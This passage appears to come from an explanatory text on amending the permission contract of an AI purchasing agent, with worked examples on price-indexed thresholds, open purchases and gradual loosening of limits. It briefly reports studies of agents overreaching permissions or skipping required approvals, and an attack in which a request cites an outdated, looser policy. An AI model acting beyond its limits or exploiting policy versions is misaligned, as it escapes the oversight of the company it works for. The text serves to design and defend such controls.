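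Tightening a rule can also do harm, as the near-absolute drug alert did when it delayed treatment. A reasonable compromise is to let either the head of purchasing or the head of finance tighten a rule alone for up to a week, after which the full procedure applies. Loosening a rule always requires the full procedure.

Past approvals are weak evidence for loosening a constraint. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had written their own permission policies were asked about 199 actions in which an agent overreached, and approved 133. If managers would also have approved bad orders, a perfect approval rate for bearing orders is little evidence that those orders were good. Comparing the orders with the factory's consumption and the manufacturer's price list is a better check.

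### Three answers to the price rise

After the manufacturer raises its prices by 8 per cent, the usual bearing order costs €51,840 and the managers face 81 large orders a day instead of 27. The company considers raising the threshold to €55,000, indexing it to bearing prices, or adding reviewers. It replays the 1,000 orders from the first day of the new prices. Suppose five of the other large orders that day fall between €50,000 and €55,000.

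| Amendment | Newly allowed | Newly reviewed or denied | Reviews left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold per order to €55,000 | None | None | 81 |
| Raise that threshold and the daily total per supplier to €55,000 | 54 bearing orders, 5 others | None | 22 |
| Index both limits, for the 54 dealers only | 54 bearing orders | None | 27 |
| Add a second reviewer | None | None | 81 |

In the first row, raising the threshold achieves nothing by itself, because a single order of €51,840 also takes the dealer over the daily total of €50,000, and the stricter verdict applies. Someone comparing the old and new wording could easily miss this.

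Raising both limits clears the queue but also releases five orders unrelated to bearings, and nobody has offered any evidence about those five.

With indexing, the limit for the dealers is €50,000 multiplied by the current list price and divided by January's. At the new prices it is €54,000, so the usual order passes. If the agent orders 5 per cent more bearings than usual, the order costs €54,432 and goes to a manager. The indexed limit therefore responds to changes in quantity but not to price rises, which is what the company wants here.

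Under the formula, the limit would rise to €100,000 if prices doubled, without anybody deciding that it should. The company therefore caps it at €55,000. The price list has to come from the manufacturer, through someone in finance, because a dealer or an agent that could edit the list could change the limit.

Adding a second reviewer changes no rule, so the diff is empty and the contract creates no new risk. But at six minutes each, 81 reviews take 8.1 hours a day instead of 2.7. According to the queueing model, about 30 per cent of the orders would still miss the 600-second deadline with two reviewers. The managers would also approve the same order 54 times a day, and would probably stop reading it.

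Indexing is the best of the three options in this case. If the 54 dealers sold many separately priced products, the company would need an index for each, and extra reviewers might be cheaper. During a ten-day shadow stage, the agent prepares the bearing orders, but staff still place them. This yields 540 proposals to compare with what staff would have ordered, though the proposals are too similar to count as 540 independent tests. The amendment expires after six months unless both heads renew it.

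### Purchases already under way

A new version may take effect in the middle of a purchase. Suppose the agent has sent a supplier the €62,000 order for machine parts but hasn't yet paid the €12,400 deposit, and the new contract requires a second signature for deposits above €10,000. The order was valid when it went out, so an auditor should judge it by the old version. The deposit falls under the new version and needs the second signature. If the second signatory refuses, the company won't pay the deposit on an order it has already placed, so the impact analysis has to list open purchases.

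A tightened rule should therefore apply at once to every step that hasn't happened yet, and a loosened rule only to orders the agent proposes after activation. Managers still decide on the orders already on hold, as they do when a rule moves back a stage. This adds a few hours at most and prevents anyone from leaving a doubtful order in the queue until the limit rises.

Approvals given before a change of context or policy also need care. Zabolotnii wrote 18 short sequences of events to test how software handles such changes. The full contract made the intended decision in all 18. A variant that still accepted earlier approvals and checks got 13 right, and one that looked only at the current state of each gate got 12. Zabolotnii also wrote the expected answers, so the results show that the rules do what their author intended, but they don't estimate how often real systems fail.

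The software has to choose which version of the contract applies, because the agent might choose the looser one. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues include an attack of this kind, in which a request names an outdated policy. Their system checks every live request against the active version and uses old versions only to replay old decisions.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) avoids the problem by having no amendments. Each contract has a fixed duration, and an active one can only become fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. The purchasing company could copy this by giving the agent a new contract every morning. Any change would then wait until the next day, which is fine for loosening a constraint but too slow for an urgent restriction. Purchases that last several days would still span more than one contract.

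Operators should tell the agent about the new rules but not rely on it to apply them. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested agents on workflows in which the evidence requirements changed along the way. An agent trained for safety finished the work in every attempt, but it had the applicable evidence and approval in only 42 of 48 attempts in a warehouse setting and 22 of 48 in public services. An agent trained only to complete the task did worse than the untrained agent in three of the four settings.

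### Many small amendments

Each amendment can look harmless while the contract slowly loses its effect. Suppose the company raises the general threshold by 8 per cent every quarter, so that it reaches about €92,500 after two years. With order sizes like those in Besanson's simulation, no single increase releases more than about four orders a day, but after all eight, only about 7 of the original 27 large orders still reach a manager.

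Constraints can also loosen without any amendment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval thresholds learned from the user's behaviour, so that the system stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is sensible for web searches, but for payments it would turn habitual approval into permission, and once the system stops asking, the user has no further chance to refuse. The growing limits in the CHANGE framework carry the same risk if the supervisor mostly agrees. Biswas and colleagues suggest the rate of successful boundary negotiations as one measure of the framework, but a supervisor who approves everything would presumably score well on it.

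A rigid contract invites workarounds, like the emergency exception that became routine in the Norwegian hospitals, so amending the contract rarely is an imperfect defence. If the purchasing company refused every change, someone would eventually mark suppliers as verified without checking them, or move bearing orders to an email account that no rule covers. The contract would look just as strict, but the log would no longer show what the company actually permits.

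An amendment at least leaves a record, so a company is better off amending often and measuring the combined effect. Every diff should compare the candidate with both the current version and the version from a fixed date, such as the last full review. In the example, the eighth proposal would then list about 20 newly allowed orders a day instead of one or two. The company can also set a yearly limit, say ten newly allowed orders a day across all amendments, and require the managing director's signature beyond it. Expiry dates help as long as both heads review the evidence again before renewing. If they renew 30 amendments in one afternoon, they are approving by habit too.
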